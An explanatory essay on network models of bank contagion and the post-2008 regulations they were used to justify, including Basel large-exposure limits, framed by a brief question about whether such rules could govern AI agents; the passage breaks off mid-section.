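# Financial rules built on simple contagion models, and whether similar rules could govern AI agents

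## How losses spread between banks in simple network models

Financial contagion is the spread of distress from one institution to others through contracts, funding, prices or loss of confidence. Since about 2000, economists have studied it with models that treat the banking system as a network. After the 2007–08 crisis, these models helped regulators make the case for capping exposures between the largest banks, moving many derivatives into clearing houses (firms that stand between the two sides of a trade) and making the most systemically important banks hold extra capital. The models were deliberately simple, and identified dangerous structures without estimating the losses they would cause. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as calling tools, transacting or instructing other systems, with little human direction. They raise a comparable problem wherever they depend on one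 another, because nobody has yet fitted a loss model to data about them. Whether the banking rules are a useful precedent depends first on what the banking models established.

### Banks, exposures and capital

A bank owns assets, such as mortgages, company loans, securities and claims on other banks. It owes liabilities, mostly deposits and borrowed money. The difference is its capital, the owners' stake, and capital takes the first loss. Suppose a bank holds assets of 100 and owes 96, so that its capital is 4. If a borrower defaults and costs it 3, the bank is weaker but can still cover everything it owes. If the default costs it 5, it has 95 against debts of 96 and is insolvent. (Regulators use the term Tier 1 capital for the bank's own funds, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorb losses while it keeps operating.)

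A bank can also get into trouble without losing anything. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so a bank whose assets exceed its debts may still lack the cash to pay everyone who asks for money today. A bank in this position, solvent but illiquid, has to sell long-term assets quickly, usually at a bad price, or call in money it has lent.

In a network model, each bank is a node and each interbank loan is a link. Each link has an exposure, the amount the lender could lose if the borrower fails to pay. When a bank defaults, its lenders write off some or all of what it owed them. Any lender whose loss exceeds its capital also defaults, causing losses for its own lenders. This repeats until a round produces no new defaults.

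### Who has lent to whom

Most later work starts from the model in *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000), a network of four regions, A to D, each with its own banks and depositors. Some depositors need their money early and some late. The share who need it early varies by region, but the total across all four stays the same. Banks can hold a short asset, which returns what they put in after one period, or a long asset, which returns more than they put in after two periods but less if they liquidate it after one. Since high demand for cash in one region coincides with low demand in another, banks insure each other by holding deposits in each other's regions. In ordinary times this works perfectly, whichever regions hold deposits in which.

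Allen and Gale then added a state of the world to which the banks had assigned zero probability: slightly more depositors than usual want their money early in region A, and no other region has spare cash to offset it. Every bank uses up its short asset first, then calls in its deposits elsewhere, and breaks into the long asset only as a last resort. But when all the regions call in their deposits at once, the claims cancel out and no new cash appears. Region A is on its own. It can liquidate some of the long asset, up to a limit that Allen and Gale call its buffer:

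b = r × [x − (1 − ω) × c₁ / R]

Here x is the bank's holding of the long asset, r is what a unit fetches if the bank liquidates it early, R is what a unit pays if held to the end, ω is the share of early withdrawers, and c₁ is the payment the bank has promised each of them. The term after the minus sign is the part of the long asset that the bank must keep so that late depositors do at least as well by waiting. If the bank liquidates any of that part, late depositors run too. Once the extra demand in A exceeds A's buffer, A's banks go bankrupt, and a deposit in A is worth less than c₁ to any holder.

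What happens next depends on the pattern of deposits. Allen and Gale compared three.

In the first network, the regions form a ring in which A holds deposits in B, B in C, C in D, and D in A. Region D therefore bears the whole interbank loss from A's failure. If that loss exceeds D's buffer, D also fails and liquidates its long assets at a loss, which makes C's loss larger than D's was. All four regions then go bankrupt. The second network is complete, meaning that every region holds deposits in every other. Each region's claim on A is half as large as in the ring, so with the same shock and parameters, each of the three neighbours can absorb its share and the crisis stays in A. In the third network, A and B hold deposits only in each other, as do C and D. The damage may reach B but cannot spread to C or D.

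One region fails in the network with all the links, four fail in the ring, and at most two fail in the network with the fewest links. Adding links to a sparse system can therefore make contagion worse before further links reduce it. Allen and Gale added qualifications that later accounts tend to omit. A complete market does not guarantee safety, since banks that are free to hold deposits anywhere may still form a ring. And when a crisis is improbable enough, preventing contagion may not be worthwhile, because the extra cash banks would need to hold earns less in every ordinary year, and depositors are better off accepting the small risk. The model supports judgements about which networks are fragile, but it does not by itself justify intervening in them.

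### The failure condition, with numbers

A real banking system is very different from a ring of four regions. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) studied large networks with arbitrary patterns of links. They distinguished how likely a cascade is from how far it spreads once it starts, two questions that earlier work had mostly treated as one.

In their model every bank spreads its interbank lending evenly over its borrowers, and a lender recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. Leaving falling asset prices aside for the moment, a bank fails after the default of a single borrower if

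K / A < 1 / j

where K is its capital, A its total interbank lending and j the number of banks it has lent to. For their simulations Gai and Kapadia set interbank lending at 20% of each bank's assets, broadly in line with figures for developed countries, and capital at 4%, which they took from the 2005 accounts of a range of large international institutions. One default then costs a bank 20/j percent of its assets. With four borrowers the loss is 5% and the bank fails. With six it is 3.3% and the bank survives. Five is the borderline, where the loss uses up the capital exactly.

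| Number of borrowers | Loss from one default (% of assets) | Exposure to each borrower (% of capital) | Defaults needed to sink the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 250 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 125 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 83 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 63 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 42 | 3 |

The third column shows that if nothing is recovered from a borrower that defaults, that default alone causes a bank to fail if and only if the bank's exposure to the borrower exceeds the bank's capital.

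Gai and Kapadia call a bank that one default can sink "vulnerable". For a cascade to sweep through a large network, each failing bank must on average bring down more than one further vulnerable bank, much as an epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person. The boundary lies where

Σ j × k × vⱼ × pⱼₖ = z

with pⱼₖ the share of banks that have j borrowers and k lenders, vⱼ the probability that a bank with j borrowers is vulnerable, z the average number of links, and the sum taken over all combinations of j and k. Two forces pull against each other in this expression. More links give a default more paths to travel along. More links also mean smaller exposures, so vⱼ falls. The equation therefore has either no solution or two, and when it has two, cascades can spread only at levels of connectivity between them. The analogy with disease breaks down here, as Gai and Kapadia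 point out. In most epidemic models additional contacts only ever add risk, and a person's chance of catching an infection from one neighbour does not depend on how the other neighbours are doing. A bank's does.

Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 identical banks with randomly drawn links. For each average number of links, they drew 1,000 networks, wiped out the outside assets of one randomly chosen bank in each, and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 0.8 when banks had between three and four links on average. Above an average of eight links, contagion occurred in at most five of every 1,000 networks, but when it did, every bank failed.

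The table explains the second half of that result. A bank with eight borrowers survives one default but fails after two. In a random network with an average of eight links, roughly one bank in ten will by chance have four borrowers or fewer, and on rare occasions the first failure happens where enough of these weak banks are close together. Once they have failed, the stronger banks around them face two or three defaults at a time. Gai and Kapadia describe such a system as "robust-yet-fragile". Shocks that look the same beforehand can cause either no further failures or total collapse, so surviving past shocks is poor evidence that a system will survive the next one. The later version of the paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), applies that lesson to the years before 2007, when the financial system had withstood some fairly large shocks.

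Gai and Kapadia relaxed several of the model's strong assumptions. Letting lenders recover part of their money makes contagion less likely but does not change the overall pattern of results. Uneven lending widens the range of connectivity in which cascades occur, because a bank with many borrowers may still have one very large exposure. Variation in capital between banks also widens it. The one change that would overturn the result is letting a bank's total lending rise faster than its number of links. Diversification would then offer no protection, and every added link would raise the risk. Gai and Kapadia thought this implausible for banks, but it is the first thing to check before applying the result to another kind of network.

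Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that denser connections between banks stabilize the system as long as shocks are small and few, but that beyond a certain point the same connections spread the damage. Suppose ten banks, each with capital of 4, lend equal amounts to an eleventh. If the eleventh fails and leaves 20 unpaid, each lender loses 2 and survives. If it leaves 60 unpaid, each loses 6 and all ten fail. If it had borrowed the whole 60 from a single bank that owed nothing to the others, only that lender would have failed. Spreading a loss helps only while each bank's share is smaller than its capital. In the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the features that make a network resilient under some conditions can be significant sources of systemic risk under others.

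This partly reconciles the models. Allen and Gale studied a small shock and found the complete network safest. Gai and Kapadia found that dense networks rarely fail, but when they do, they fail completely. Both findings are compatible with a threshold, and they imply conflicting policies only if either is taken as a general claim about connectedness.

### Runs between banks

In the models so far, a bank harms other banks by failing to repay them. A bank that can repay its debts can do similar harm by calling in money it has lent.

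Freixas, Parigi and Rochet (1999), in *Systemic Risk, Interbank Relations and Liquidity Provision by the Central Bank*, modelled depositors who do not know in advance where they will need to spend their money. Credit lines between banks let them move funds from place to place without each bank holding large idle reserves. But as Yellen (2013) explained in *Interconnectedness and Systemic Risk*, a speech she gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, depositors at each bank may withdraw early because they expect depositors at the other banks to do so, and the withdrawals then force the liquidation they feared. Freixas and colleagues call this outcome gridlock, and it can occur even if every bank is solvent. Because gridlock is a failure of coordination, more capital does not obviously cure it, so they examined the central bank's role as a coordinator. They also examined whether closing one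 insolvent bank sets off a chain reaction, which depends on the pattern of payments between locations.

*Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models numerically how the withdrawal of lending spreads through a network of banks. The banks borrow from each other without collateral and also through repo, which is borrowing cash against securities. The repo lender applies a discount called a haircut. At a haircut of 10%, securities worth 100 raise 90 in cash. A bank that runs short of cash stops lending to other banks and takes its money back, which may leave those banks short too.

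A bank starts hoarding cash when a withdrawal exceeds its spare cash, just as it fails when a loss exceeds its capital. In the baseline, each bank has borrowed 15% of its balance sheet from other banks, in equal parts, and holds 2% in liquid assets. If it has z lenders and one withdraws, it loses 15/z percent. With seven lenders that is 2.1%, more than it holds, so it starts hoarding cash too. With eight it is 1.9%, which the bank can cover. The tipping point is therefore 15/2 = 7.5 lenders. Each bank has also pledged other securities, worth 10% of its balance sheet, for repo. If haircuts rise from 10% to 20% throughout the market, these securities raise 8% of the balance sheet instead of 9%, so spare cash falls from 2% to 1% and the tipping point doubles to 15 lenders. Simulations of 250 banks with randomly drawn links approximately confirmed the baseline result. The probability of a systemic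 crisis began to fall from near certainty at around 7.5 links, and when a crisis did break out it always reached the whole network.

These results depend on the assumption that a hoarding bank withdraws everything it has lent. Gai and colleagues chose this assumption to get the sharpest results. When they let banks withdraw only their shortfall plus half of the remainder, collapse became far less likely. The thresholds therefore depend on how banks are assumed to behave as much as on their balance sheets.

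The same simulations include hubs, which real banking networks have but the older models left out. Gai and colleagues compared a random network, in which most banks have a similar number of links, with a concentrated one, in which a few banks have very many. When the first shock struck a random bank and average connectivity was low, the concentrated network did better, because most of its banks are peripheral and their troubles don't spread. When the shock struck the most connected lender, contagion in the concentrated network was nearly certain over a very wide range of connectivity. In the random network, targeting the shock made little difference. Yellen concluded that the intuition from Allen and Gale about highly connected networks "can be misleading".

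In a network with hubs, the same total of liquid assets also protects better when the biggest lenders hold more of it. In their model, Gai and colleagues raised liquid assets from 2% to 3.5% at every bank, and crises became rarer. They then kept the average at 3.5% but set each bank's requirement at 2% plus a tenth of its interbank assets, so that banks that lent more to other banks held more liquid assets. Crises were rarer and spread to fewer banks than under the uniform rule.

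Banks in all these simulations react mechanically, but in practice they also react to what they do not know. In *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013), each bank knows its own counterparties but not its counterparties' counterparties. This ignorance does no harm in calm times, but when a bank gets into trouble, every other bank needs to know more of the network to work out whether it is safe. According to Yellen, the banks in the model respond by assuming that the network has the worst possible shape for them, so they sell and withdraw more than they would with full information. Healthy banks that might have bought the assets stay out of the market. Caballero and Simsek identify a vicious circle in which each buyer that pulls back enlarges the cascade, and the larger cascade is harder to understand, which drives off more buyers.

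The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 fits this account fairly well. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recalled in the speech *Rethinking the financial network* that market participants believed Lehman was a counterparty to around $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Net payouts on Lehman's contracts came to about $5 billion, a thousandth of that. But by then the market for these swaps had frozen, and banks had hoarded cash because they were afraid of lending to infected banks. A model that tracks only defaults along known links would have predicted little of this.

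### Shared assets and falling prices

Two banks that have never dealt with each other can fail on the same day because both hold the same kind of mortgage. This is called common exposure, where one shock hits many parties at once without passing between them. The distinction from contagion matters for rules because a limit on lending between the two banks would not help either of them. Haldane argued that common exposure grew before 2007 through behaviour that looked prudent. Each firm diversified into whatever business was then paying well, and because they all did so, their balance sheets became alike.

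Fire sales have features of both contagion and common exposure. When a distressed bank sells assets quickly, their price drops, and every other bank that holds them has to mark down its own holdings. Distress therefore passes between banks through a market price, without any contract between them. Gai and Kapadia added this channel to their model by assuming that selling a tenth of the system's illiquid assets lowers their price by 10%. Illiquid assets make up 80% of each bank's balance sheet, so a 5% price fall costs every bank 4% of its assets, which is all of its capital. Banks need to sell only about a twentieth of the system's illiquid assets to cause that fall. In the simulations, fire sales made cascades larger and extended the range of connectivity in which they occur, but the difference was modest, partly because cascades in the basic model were already close to total. Gai and Kapadia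 also noted that their model probably understates the effect, because real prices start to fall before any bank defaults.

Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), in *Liquidity risk and contagion*, gave a reason to take asset prices at least as seriously as loans. Direct credit links make up only a limited part of financial institutions' balance sheets, so a study of those links alone will tend to find little danger. The paper also suggests that liquid assets can sometimes protect a system better than capital, because even a lot of capital may not be enough when prices swing widely.

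The channels also reinforce one another. The bank with six borrowers survives a single default, which costs it 3.3%. If a recession first lowers its capital from 4% to 3%, the same default makes it fail. A common shock like this makes every similar bank vulnerable at the same time, without changing any of the links between banks. Network structure by itself predicts rather little, so Glasserman and Young's survey of the field concentrates on how structure interacts with leverage, size, common exposures and short-term funding.

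### What the models can support

Economists distinguish between stylized and calibrated models. A stylized model is deliberately simple and is used to show the direction of an effect, or the conditions under which it appears. A calibrated model has parameters fitted to data, so that it yields numerical estimates for a real system. Allen and Gale's model is clearly stylized, and *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) calls it that. Gai and Kapadia's simulations are easier to mistake for a calibrated model because their figures for capital and interbank lending come from real banks, but the simulated banks are identical and the links between them are random. The 0.8 in their results is the probability of contagion in an imaginary network, so supervisors could not use it as a forecast.

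Researchers have also built models from actual or estimated data on interbank loans, removing one bank at a time from a national system and tracing the resulting losses. Gai and Kapadia's review of this work describes mixed results. Studies of American and British banks found limited scope for contagion, while studies of German and Dutch banks found somewhat more. In Italy, few banks could start a cascade, but the worst cases affected large parts of the system. When the Belgian and Italian networks both moved from a fairly complete structure towards one organized around several large centres, the risk of contagion appeared to fall in Belgium and rise in Italy. The data were also limited. Banks typically reported their interbank exposures for one day in each quarter, leaving out loans made and repaid within the day, and national supervisors generally could not see what foreign banks had lent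 to domestic ones.

The simple models support some conclusions about the direction of effects. In every version, more capital and more liquid assets make cascades less likely. Smaller exposures relative to capital make each lender less likely to fail when a borrower defaults. The models also show that thresholds exist, so a system can deteriorate for some time without visible effect and then collapse after a small further shock. In a concentrated network, the nodes that matter most are the hubs. Yellen cites an empirical study of some 3,000 Brazilian banks by Cont, Moussa and Santos, which finds that a bank's position matters as well as its size, so a bank with many weak counterparties may be more dangerous than one with as many strong ones. Later theory generalizes the thresholds in these models. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* derives a criterion for whether a large and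 uneven network can withstand the insolvency of a small group of its members.

These models can't be used to calculate expected losses, because they assume the first failure happens and don't estimate its probability. The calculation also needs a recovery rate, which Gai and Kapadia set to zero, arguing that nobody knows it in the middle of a crisis.

The models do not determine the right size for a limit on exposures, because the number of defaults a bank should be able to survive has to come from outside them. Given that number and the share of their money that lenders recover, the failure condition determines how low the cap must be. If lenders recover nothing, capping each exposure just below 100% of capital guarantees that a bank survives one default. The cap has to be below half of capital to guarantee that it survives two, and below a quarter for four. If lenders can count on recovering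 half of their money, each of these caps can be twice as high.

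## From network models to the case for regulation, 2009 to 2013

In April 2009, seven months after Lehman's failure, Haldane used the network models to argue for changes in financial regulation. He said the financial system had become both more complex and less diverse, and that ecologists and engineers would have expected such a system to be fragile.

Haldane's main evidence on connectedness came from the cross-border assets and liabilities of 18 countries. Between 1985 and 2005 these holdings grew about 14-fold and the links between countries about sixfold, with a few countries acting as hubs. He thought the same was probably true of banks, but his data covered only countries. The data also supported his picture of hubs less firmly than he suggested. The distribution of links becomes more skewed as a few hubs dominate a network, but in his table skewness fell from 8.0 in 1995 to 3.1 in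 2005.

Haldane's first proposal was to map the network. Supervisors collected data on individual banks but little on the links between them. He compared this to studying an electricity grid with data on the power stations but none on the power lines. He suggested starting from one institution and following its links outward. He thought that in early 2007 few of the world's largest financial institutions were more than two or three links away from American International Group (AIG), the insurer whose losses on credit derivatives led to a government rescue in September 2008.

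Haldane also wanted the most connected institutions to be safer than the rest. Health officials can slow some epidemics most efficiently by vaccinating "super-spreaders", the few people who infect most of the others. Haldane plotted global banks' capital ratios against their size and found essentially no relationship. On a simpler measure that ignores how risky the assets are, the larger banks had, if anything, less capital. He noted that targeting helps only in a network with hubs and has no value where links are random.

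The last group of proposals would change the network's shape. Haldane borrowed a parable from the economist Herbert Simon about two makers of 1,000-part watches. One assembles each watch part by part and loses the whole unfinished watch whenever someone interrupts him. The other builds units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while the second completes about nine in ten of the units he starts. The financial equivalent might be to separate commercial from investment banking, as American law did for much of the twentieth century, though Haldane thought this answer could be wrong or too narrow.

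He was more definite about clearing houses. He simulated how uncertain the price of a credit default swap becomes when the buyer knows little about the seller's other counterparties. Extra counterparties slightly reduced the uncertainty in calm conditions but increased it in a crisis, roughly in proportion to their number. Replacing them all with a single counterparty, the clearing house, reduced the uncertainty in every case he simulated, provided the clearing house itself could not fail.

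### The ecological analogy and its critics

Haldane developed these ideas with Robert May, an ecologist, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011). In the 1970s May had overturned the belief that complex ecosystems are naturally stable. In a large ecosystem with random interactions, stability disappears once

m × a² > 1

where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. With ten links of strength 0.3 the left-hand side is 0.9 and the system is stable. At strength 0.35 it is about 1.2 and the system is not.

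Haldane and May used a model from *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009) in which all banks are identical. As in Gai and Kapadia's simulations, more links between banks make further failures less likely but more widespread when they occur. Losses on loans shrink at each step because lenders share them, whereas asset prices fall further as more banks fail. Haldane and May thought falling prices were almost certainly more important.

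They also used a simple calculation to show the danger of banks that are all alike. It involves two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset has a 1% chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both banks diversify by splitting their money equally between the two assets, the calculation puts each bank's chance of failing at 0.02%, fifty times lower, but the banks always fail together, so the chance that both fail doubles to 0.02%.

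Haldane and May did not ask which arrangement is better overall. On these numbers, diversification does more harm than good only if losing both banks is about 200 times as bad as losing one. The case for keeping banks different therefore depends on how much worse a general collapse is than a series of separate failures, which has to be judged separately from this calculation.

Haldane and May drew largely the same policy lessons as Haldane had in his speech, but wrote more about capital. Regulators had tried to give every bank roughly the same small probability of failure. Haldane and May wanted requirements to depend instead on how much damage a bank's failure would do to the system, so that the super-spreaders would hold more capital and liquid assets. They also wanted all banks to build up capital in booms and draw on it in recessions.

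*Nature* printed two responses in the same issue. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that small changes to a network model's assumptions, or to what counts as a node or a link, can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Market participants and the links between them can also change instantly, which standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for. He wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone based policy on such a model, and asked whether readers would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The models he criticized included one of derivatives markets that Haldane and May had borrowed. Its creators had warned that applying it to real markets would require estimates they did not have.

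The economist Thomas Lux defended the analogy, with reservations. Banking regulation had focused on individual institutions and neglected the interactions between them, and other sciences had found that similar patterns of connection can produce similar behaviour in very different systems. But he too wanted researchers to measure how derivatives change the network and to study how banks choose whom to deal with.

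### What simulations with bank data found

Studies that trace the effects of a bank's failure through actual or estimated interbank loans date back to the late 1990s. Upper (2011) surveyed more than 15 of them in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concluded that contagion through interbank loans was likely to be rare but could destroy a sizeable part of a banking system. He had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier version, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, published in August 2007.

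The worst cases varied widely. In a German study, one failure could bring down banks with 76% of the system's assets. That figure fell below 10% when banks could net what they owed each other, so that only the difference was at risk. It fell to 15% when the model instead included the guarantees that protected many German banks. Worst cases in Belgium, Italy and Britain were between 16% and 20%, while Swedish and Hungarian studies found little contagion.

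Part of the variation came from missing data. A system of 100 banks has 9,900 possible loans from one bank to another, but the balance sheets give only each bank's total lending and total borrowing, which makes 200 figures. Researchers often filled the gap by assuming that every bank spread its lending as evenly as possible. Upper expected this assumption to make contagion look less likely than it was, and more severe when it happened. Comparisons with reported loans in Italy and Belgium broadly matched his expectation, but in a Dutch comparison the method underestimated contagion.

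The simulations also needed an estimate of how much lenders lose when a bank defaults, and past failures were a poor guide. When the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, its creditors expected to lose far more than they did. They had recovered 72% of their money by 1999, but lenders have to react to a default long before they know their final losses.

Upper considered two omissions more serious. Most studies began with the failure of a single bank, although most banking crises begin with a shock that hits many banks at once. An Austrian study that simulated common shocks found contagion much more likely after those shocks had weakened the banks. The simulations also left out how real banks respond to approaching trouble, by cutting credit lines, refusing to renew loans and selling assets. Many studies excluded derivatives or foreign banks, and none included the money market funds that suffered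 a run after Lehman failed.

A focus on default losses can miss widespread cash shortages. When a Swiss study simulated the immediate recall of all interbank loans, banks with just under 5% of the system's assets became insolvent, but banks with almost 90% of the assets ran out of cash.

The historical record does not settle the question either. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though Herstatt's collapse arguably came close to causing one. But governments usually step in first. Almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in an earlier study involved a bailout of some kind. The finding that contagion was unlikely applied to losses on interbank loans, with most other channels excluded. It gave reason to doubt that limits on interbank lending would do much on their own, but it was little help in judging the danger from runs or falling prices.

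### Acting without knowing the size of the effect

By January 2013 regulators had agreed on many of the reforms, and Yellen cited particular papers to defend them. She used the work of Gai and colleagues on hubs to support extra capital for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Caballero and Simsek's work on ignorance supported central clearing and variation margin, which is collateral that covers losses from past price changes. If firms know that their counterparties have no large unpaid losses, they have less reason to assume the worst. She cited Allen and Gale to support initial margin, which is collateral against losses that might follow a default and could stop one failure from spreading.

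Critics had asked whether regulators should treat interconnectedness as a source of systemic risk at all. Yellen called the question legitimate, but said that "a lack of complete certainty about potential outcomes is not a justification for inaction", given the size of the threat.

Her reply assumes that systemic crises do very great harm, that regulators know which changes would reduce the danger but not by how much, and that the rules would be tolerable even if the models behind them were wrong.

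The harm was large. In his slides *What Can Finance Learn?*, Haldane (2012) put Britain's cumulative loss of output at £540 billion on one estimate and £2 trillion on another, or 37% and 139% of a year's pre-crisis GDP. But these figures cover the whole crisis, and a rule can prevent only the harm that passes through the links it changes. In *Monitoring the Financial System*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2013) distinguished the triggers of a crisis from the vulnerabilities that amplify them. He argued that losses on subprime mortgages would have done far less damage without existing weaknesses in securitization and short-term funding. If he was right, the structure of the system mattered a great deal, but he did not estimate how much of the harm came from the links between banks.

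The second premise is the weakest, because it holds for some changes and fails for others. More capital reduces contagion in all the models. Extra capital for hubs helps if the network has hubs, and supervisors can check whether it does. But the models give conflicting results on whether a system should have more links or fewer. In one set of simulations that Upper describes, contagion rose and fell twice as the number of links increased. In Haldane's simulations of swap prices, extra links helped in calm conditions and did harm in a crisis. Johnson's objection is strong against rules on the number of links, and much weaker against higher capital.

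The problem extends to exposure limits. Gai and Kapadia's simulated banks lend five times their capital to other banks. If a regulator capped each loan at a quarter of capital and the banks kept lending as much as before, each would need at least 20 borrowers. Each default would do less damage, but the network would be denser, and rare failures spread furthest in dense networks. If the banks lent less instead, they would lose less in a default but also give up some of the insurance against cash shortages that led them to lend to each other. The direction of the effect depends on how banks respond.

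Hardly anyone disputed the third premise. In May 2013, Bernanke still described network analysis as a promising tool under development. Yet if regulators do not know the size of a benefit, they cannot show that it exceeds the cost. A derivatives trade association had estimated that initial margin could tie up as much as $1.7 trillion in liquid assets worldwide. Yellen promised to balance such costs against the reduction in systemic risk, but she could quantify only the costs.

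The rules also differ in how much harm they could do if the model behind them is wrong. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it remains useful if a crisis comes from a source the models left out, and Bernanke recommended it partly for that reason. The drawbacks, as Yellen acknowledged, are that some borrowers may pay more and that banks may look for ways around the rules. A mistake about clearing could be much worse, because the rule concentrates risk in a clearing house, which could become a single point of failure if it is badly run. Yellen accepted this and pointed to the stronger supervision that American law had introduced for clearing houses. Her argument therefore justifies capital requirements fairly well, but it justifies mandatory clearing only if that supervision works.

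### Whether the models came before the rules

Yellen's speech might suggest that economists discovered the dangers and regulators then wrote the rules. The dates fit that account poorly.

| Date | Research and speeches | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | | The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issues guidance on large exposures |
| 2000 | Allen and Gale publish their model | |
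| 2008 | Gai and Kapadia's working paper appears | The US government rescues AIG |
| April 2009 | Haldane proposes mapping, targeted regulation and wider clearing | |
| September 2009 | | G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh commit to central clearing of standardized derivatives |
| October 2009 | May and Arinaminpathy publish their model | |
| January 2011 | Haldane and May draw policy lessons from it | |
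| November 2011 | | The Basel Committee issues its capital framework for G-SIBs |
| January 2013 | Yellen links the reforms to named papers | |
| September 2013 | | International regulators issue final margin standards for derivatives outside clearing houses |
| April 2014 | | The Basel Committee issues its final standard on large exposures |

The 1991 guidance on exposures predates all the network models behind the case for reform, so they cannot have inspired the basic idea and at most helped to justify a stricter version of it. Clearing has a similar history. Clearing houses date from the nineteenth century, and Haldane welcomed initiatives to clear credit default swaps that had begun during the previous 18 months. AIG had also given governments a vivid reason to act. Bernanke told Congress in March 2009 that AIG's failure would have posed unacceptable risks to the global financial system.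 As far as Upper knew, the simulations he surveyed had played no significant role in policy decisions during the crisis.

In Pittsburgh, the G20 also endorsed work on bank capital and liquidity that the Basel Committee had already begun. Much of the research came later. Yellen counted 311 publications on systemic risk or interconnectedness between 1988 and 2006, and 624 from 2007 to the time of her speech. The banking rules are an imperfect precedent for regulating on the strength of a simple model alone, because regulators were responding to a recent crisis that also prompted much of the research, and some of the tools were already in use.

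The evidence that the models influenced regulation is stronger for the G-SIB framework. The framework came two and a half years after Haldane called for targeting super-spreaders, and interconnectedness is a significant part of the score that determines which banks need extra capital. But Haldane had mentioned in 2009 that the American and Swiss authorities were already planning tighter requirements for systemic institutions. By 2012 he was describing the new requirements in his slides as extra buffers for super-spreaders, but using the models' language afterwards does not prove that the models shaped the decision.

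Publication dates don't rule out earlier influence either. Haldane and Kapadia worked at the Bank of England, so officials there could have known the results before they appeared in journals.

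## Limits on exposures between the largest banks

The Basel Committee's 1991 guidance recommended capping a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25% of the bank's total capital. It did not specify how banks should measure an exposure or when they should treat two companies as a single counterparty, and national rules diverged. The Committee's 2013 consultation paper, *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures*, reports a survey of member countries that found limits ranging from 10% to 50% of capital.

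The Basel Committee published the final standard a year later, in *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014). The standard limits a bank's exposure to any single counterparty to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, and a G-SIB's exposure to another G-SIB to 15%. The Committee set January 2019 as the starting date.

Even the limit that stayed at 25% became tighter, because it is now a percentage of Tier 1 capital rather than total capital. Take a bank with Tier 1 capital of 80 and another 20 of weaker capital, which absorbs losses only once the bank has failed. The 1991 guidance allowed it an exposure of up to 25, while the new standard allows up to 20.

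Capital requirements alone do not address this risk, because their formulas assume that a bank has spread its lending over an infinite number of tiny loans. A bank that has lent 1,000 to one company faces the same requirement as a bank that has lent 1 to each of a thousand similar companies, although a single default could ruin the first bank and would barely affect the second. The Committee listed Johnson Matthey Bankers in London, in 1984, among the banks brought down by concentrated exposures.

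### Measuring an exposure

For an ordinary loan, the exposure is the amount on the bank's books. The bank may not reduce it because the borrower has a good credit rating or because creditors usually recover something in a bankruptcy. The Committee wanted to limit how much a bank could lose if a counterparty suddenly failed, and a bank that has lent 100 could lose all 100.

Large banks have models that would measure exposures more finely, and supervisors already let many of them use those models to calculate capital requirements. In the 2013 consultation, the Basel Committee considered allowing the models for the exposure limit too, but decided that "model risk should have no bearing on exposure values". It accepted that a well-designed model covers more kinds of risk than a standard formula, and that a ban would create extra work for banks that used models. But two banks with the same exposure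 might report different figures if each used its own model, and the models for derivatives estimated typical exposures, whereas the limit was about the worst case. The Committee also described the limit as a backstop to capital requirements, and a backstop that relied on the same models could fail along with them.

The regulators who wrote this rule had models of individual exposures but chose a cruder measure, knowing it would treat safe and risky borrowers alike.

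The current text, the Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, applies the same approach to more complicated positions. For derivatives, banks use a standard formula that takes what the counterparty would owe today and adds an allowance for future price changes. For bonds and shares held for trading, they assume that the issuer defaults at once and that they recover nothing.

A guarantee moves the guaranteed part of a bank's exposure from the borrower to the guarantor. If a bank lends 100 to a company and an insurer guarantees 40, the bank has an exposure of 60 to the company and 40 to the insurer. Similarly, if financial collateral covers part of a loan, the bank has an exposure to the collateral's issuer for that part. Counting exposures to guarantors addresses one of the fears of September 2008, when investors believed that several of the largest financial institutions had bought a great deal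 of protection from AIG. The Committee softened this treatment for some credit default swaps that banks use to hedge trading positions.

The limits also apply to exposures a bank holds through a fund. If its share of any one asset in the fund amounts to at least 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital, the bank has to identify the company behind that asset and add the amount to anything else the company owes it. If it cannot find out what is behind a larger fund investment, it must assign the whole investment to an "unknown client". All such investments count as exposures to the same unknown client, and the 25% limit applies to their sum. The bank therefore has a reason to find out what its funds hold, because investments it cannot identify reduce how much more it can invest in this way.

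In its consultation, the Committee argued that banks should count undrawn credit lines in full, because a failing company will draw every line it has. The current text instead lets banks use the conversion factors from the capital rules, with a floor of 10%. An unused line of 100 may therefore count as only 10, even though the bank could lose the whole 100.

### Counterparties that would fail together

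A limit on each counterparty does little if several of them would fail together. Banks must therefore apply the limit to each group of "connected counterparties" as a whole.

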